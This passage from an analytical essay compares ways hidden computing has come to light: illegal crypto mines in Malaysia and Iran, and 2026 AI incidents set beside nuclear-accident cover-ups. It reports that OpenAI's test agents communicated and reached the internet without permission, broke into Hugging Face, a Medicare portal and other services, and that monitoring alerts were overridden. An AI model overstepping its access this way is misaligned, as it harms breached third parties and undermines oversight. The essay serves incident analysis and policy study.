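Noise and fires have exposed other cryptocurrency mines in Malaysia. In June 2022 complaints about noise led police to 36 machines in a house in Sepang, according to The Vibes' *Loud noises expose bitcoin mining activity* (2022). The Star's *Explosion, smoke led to discovery of illegal cryptocurrency mining operation* (2025) reports that firefighters broke into an empty house near Kuala Lumpur on 11 February 2025 after a short circuit caused a fire. Police seized just nine mining machines there, according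 to Sinar Daily's *Blast in Bandar Puncak Alam leads to Bitcoin mining crackdown* (2025). Sarawak Energy's *Fire Caused by Tampered House Connections Leads to Discovery of Cryptocurrency Mining* (2021) describes a fire that exposed another mine in the state of Sarawak in 2021.

The official figures allow a rough guess at how long a mine lasts before someone finds it. The average loss was about 330,000 ringgit per site. VNA's *Bitcoin mining power theft causes great losses for Malaysia* (2026) describes two houses suspected of stealing about 34,000 ringgit's worth of power a month. If that is the total for both and they are typical, then:

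330,000 ringgit ÷ 17,000 ringgit a month ≈ 19 months.

If the 34,000 ringgit was for each house, the answer is about ten months. Two houses are a tiny sample, and the calculation leaves out undiscovered mines, so the average for all mines could be much longer.

At an assumed price of half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, a house with losses of 17,000 ringgit a month would draw about 47 kilowatts, enough to run only 36 H100s with their cooling. Malaysia has therefore found thousands of sites far too small for a satellite search to detect. All the stolen power averaged about 180 megawatts, more than four times what a 10^26 run needs, but it went to scattered machines that are generally useless for training AI models.

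Theft makes these mines easier to find, because the power company loses money and can compare the electricity it supplies with what customers pay for. A secret AI project that paid its bills would leave no such gap, and a government running one could also tell the power company not to ask questions.

An internet outage in Iran, linked to the 2025 conflict with Israel, accidentally revealed hidden computing across the country when national electricity use fell by 2,400 megawatts. Iran International reports that the state power company, Tavanir, attributed the drop to more than 900,000 illegal mining machines shutting down. That is about 2.7 kilowatts each, which is plausible for a mining machine, but Tavanir may have calculated the number of machines from the drop. Offices and shops also use less power in wartime, and Tavanir was struggling with shortages, so it had a reason to blame miners.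 The outage did not show where the machines were. An AI training run might not have contributed to the drop, since it could continue without the internet.

### Forsmark or Kyshtym

| What came out | First outside knowledge | Public exposure | Official admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's unreleased prototype and mass testing | Week of 13 July 2026 (the attack, but not its source) | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (its source) | 21 July 2026 |
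| OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal, 19 June 2026 | 10 September 2026 | By 24 September 2026 | 10 September 2026, privately |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos | Before 26 March 2026 (customers) | 26 March 2026 | 26 March 2026 |
| xAI's extra turbines in Memphis | By 1 August 2024 (unpermitted turbines) | 9 April 2025 (35 present), 24 April (33 hot) | The mayor confirmed 35 in April 2025, but said only 15 were on |
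| xAI's turbines in Southaven | November 2025 | November 2025 | Permit application, 14 January 2026 |
| Cryptocurrency mine near Kuala Lumpur | 11 February 2025 | 12 February 2025 | None known |

The Hugging Face break-in is the closest parallel to Forsmark, because in both cases a system installed for another purpose helped to expose a secret. The Swedish plant had installed its gate monitors to catch its own contamination, and Hugging Face had installed its alarms to protect its own servers.

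The two cases differ most in attribution. Sweden's defense laboratory quickly traced the fallout to a reactor accident, while Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but still could not identify the model. Comparing the attacker's behavior with how known models behave would have helped little, because nobody outside OpenAI had used the prototype. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the police and hired forensic specialists, who might eventually have traced it, but OpenAI came forward first.

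OpenAI's agents got into at least six outside systems: Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and accounts on four other online services. Only Hugging Face is known to have noticed without OpenAI's help. Foreigners detected and traced the material from one of six Soviet accidents, which is the same rate. The comparison makes the AI cases look better than they were, because Hugging Face detected the attack but had not traced it.

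The Medicare breach is a little like Kyshtym, because OpenAI knew about it for a month or so before telling the people affected. The Soviet government kept silent about Kyshtym for much longer, almost 32 years. But the CIA had heard rumors of that accident within eight months, while Australia apparently had no hint of the breach until OpenAI's email arrived.

Some of OpenAI's earlier silence looks more like the weekend of 26 April 1986, when Swedish and Finnish instruments recorded the fallout and nobody acted. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI says the people who led its response to a related problem on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' communication was. The company wrote this account itself,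 and Wijk and colleagues did not examine how it handled the warnings.

Anthropic's mistake and the Memphis turbines both resemble the sheep deaths near Dugway. In 1968 the army's denial lasted a week before the Pentagon accidentally released a document that disproved it. The mayor's claim about the turbines lasted about two weeks at most. A government that controlled its press and owned the data center would have much less reason to admit the truth.

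None of the escapes revealed a hidden data center, partly because most computing doesn't require a connection outside the building. OpenAI's agents became visible when they broke into other people's systems. Such break-ins may become more common as developers train models on tasks that use real software. OpenAI's timeline shows an agent reaching the internet on 26 May, while the prototype and similar models were in training. A secret training run of this kind could therefore be exposed, although its owner could prevent most such leaks by physically disconnecting the site from outside networks.

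### What regulators have asked for

The first official demands for information concerned the accidents themselves. In late August 2026 Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents, according to Axios. These inquiries may reveal more about how OpenAI tests its models, but investigators have no particular reason to establish how much computing went into training them.

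Australia set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by government agencies. Information Age reports that the breach has also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. A deadline for reporting breaches would only partly address the prime minister's complaint. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a requirement to report within three days of discovery would have meant telling Australia by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did but still 57 days after the agent broke in.

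xAI came under pressure through air pollution law. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stated that even portable or temporary turbines require permits. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse has since demanded answers about the company's turbines, and the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* cites the thermal pictures from Memphis. A permit application must describe the equipment, which helps outsiders estimate how much power a site can generate, but it would not show power drawn from the grid.

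METR has proposed that companies let independent investigators in after serious incidents. The Decoder reports that the investigators would find out which models were involved, what safeguards were on, and whether agents had colluded or deceived people. They would also try to trace the behavior to particular training runs, which might take weeks or months. For that they would need the company's training records, which would also let them check whether the company had left a run out of its reports. But METR's plan would give them access only after an incident had come to light.
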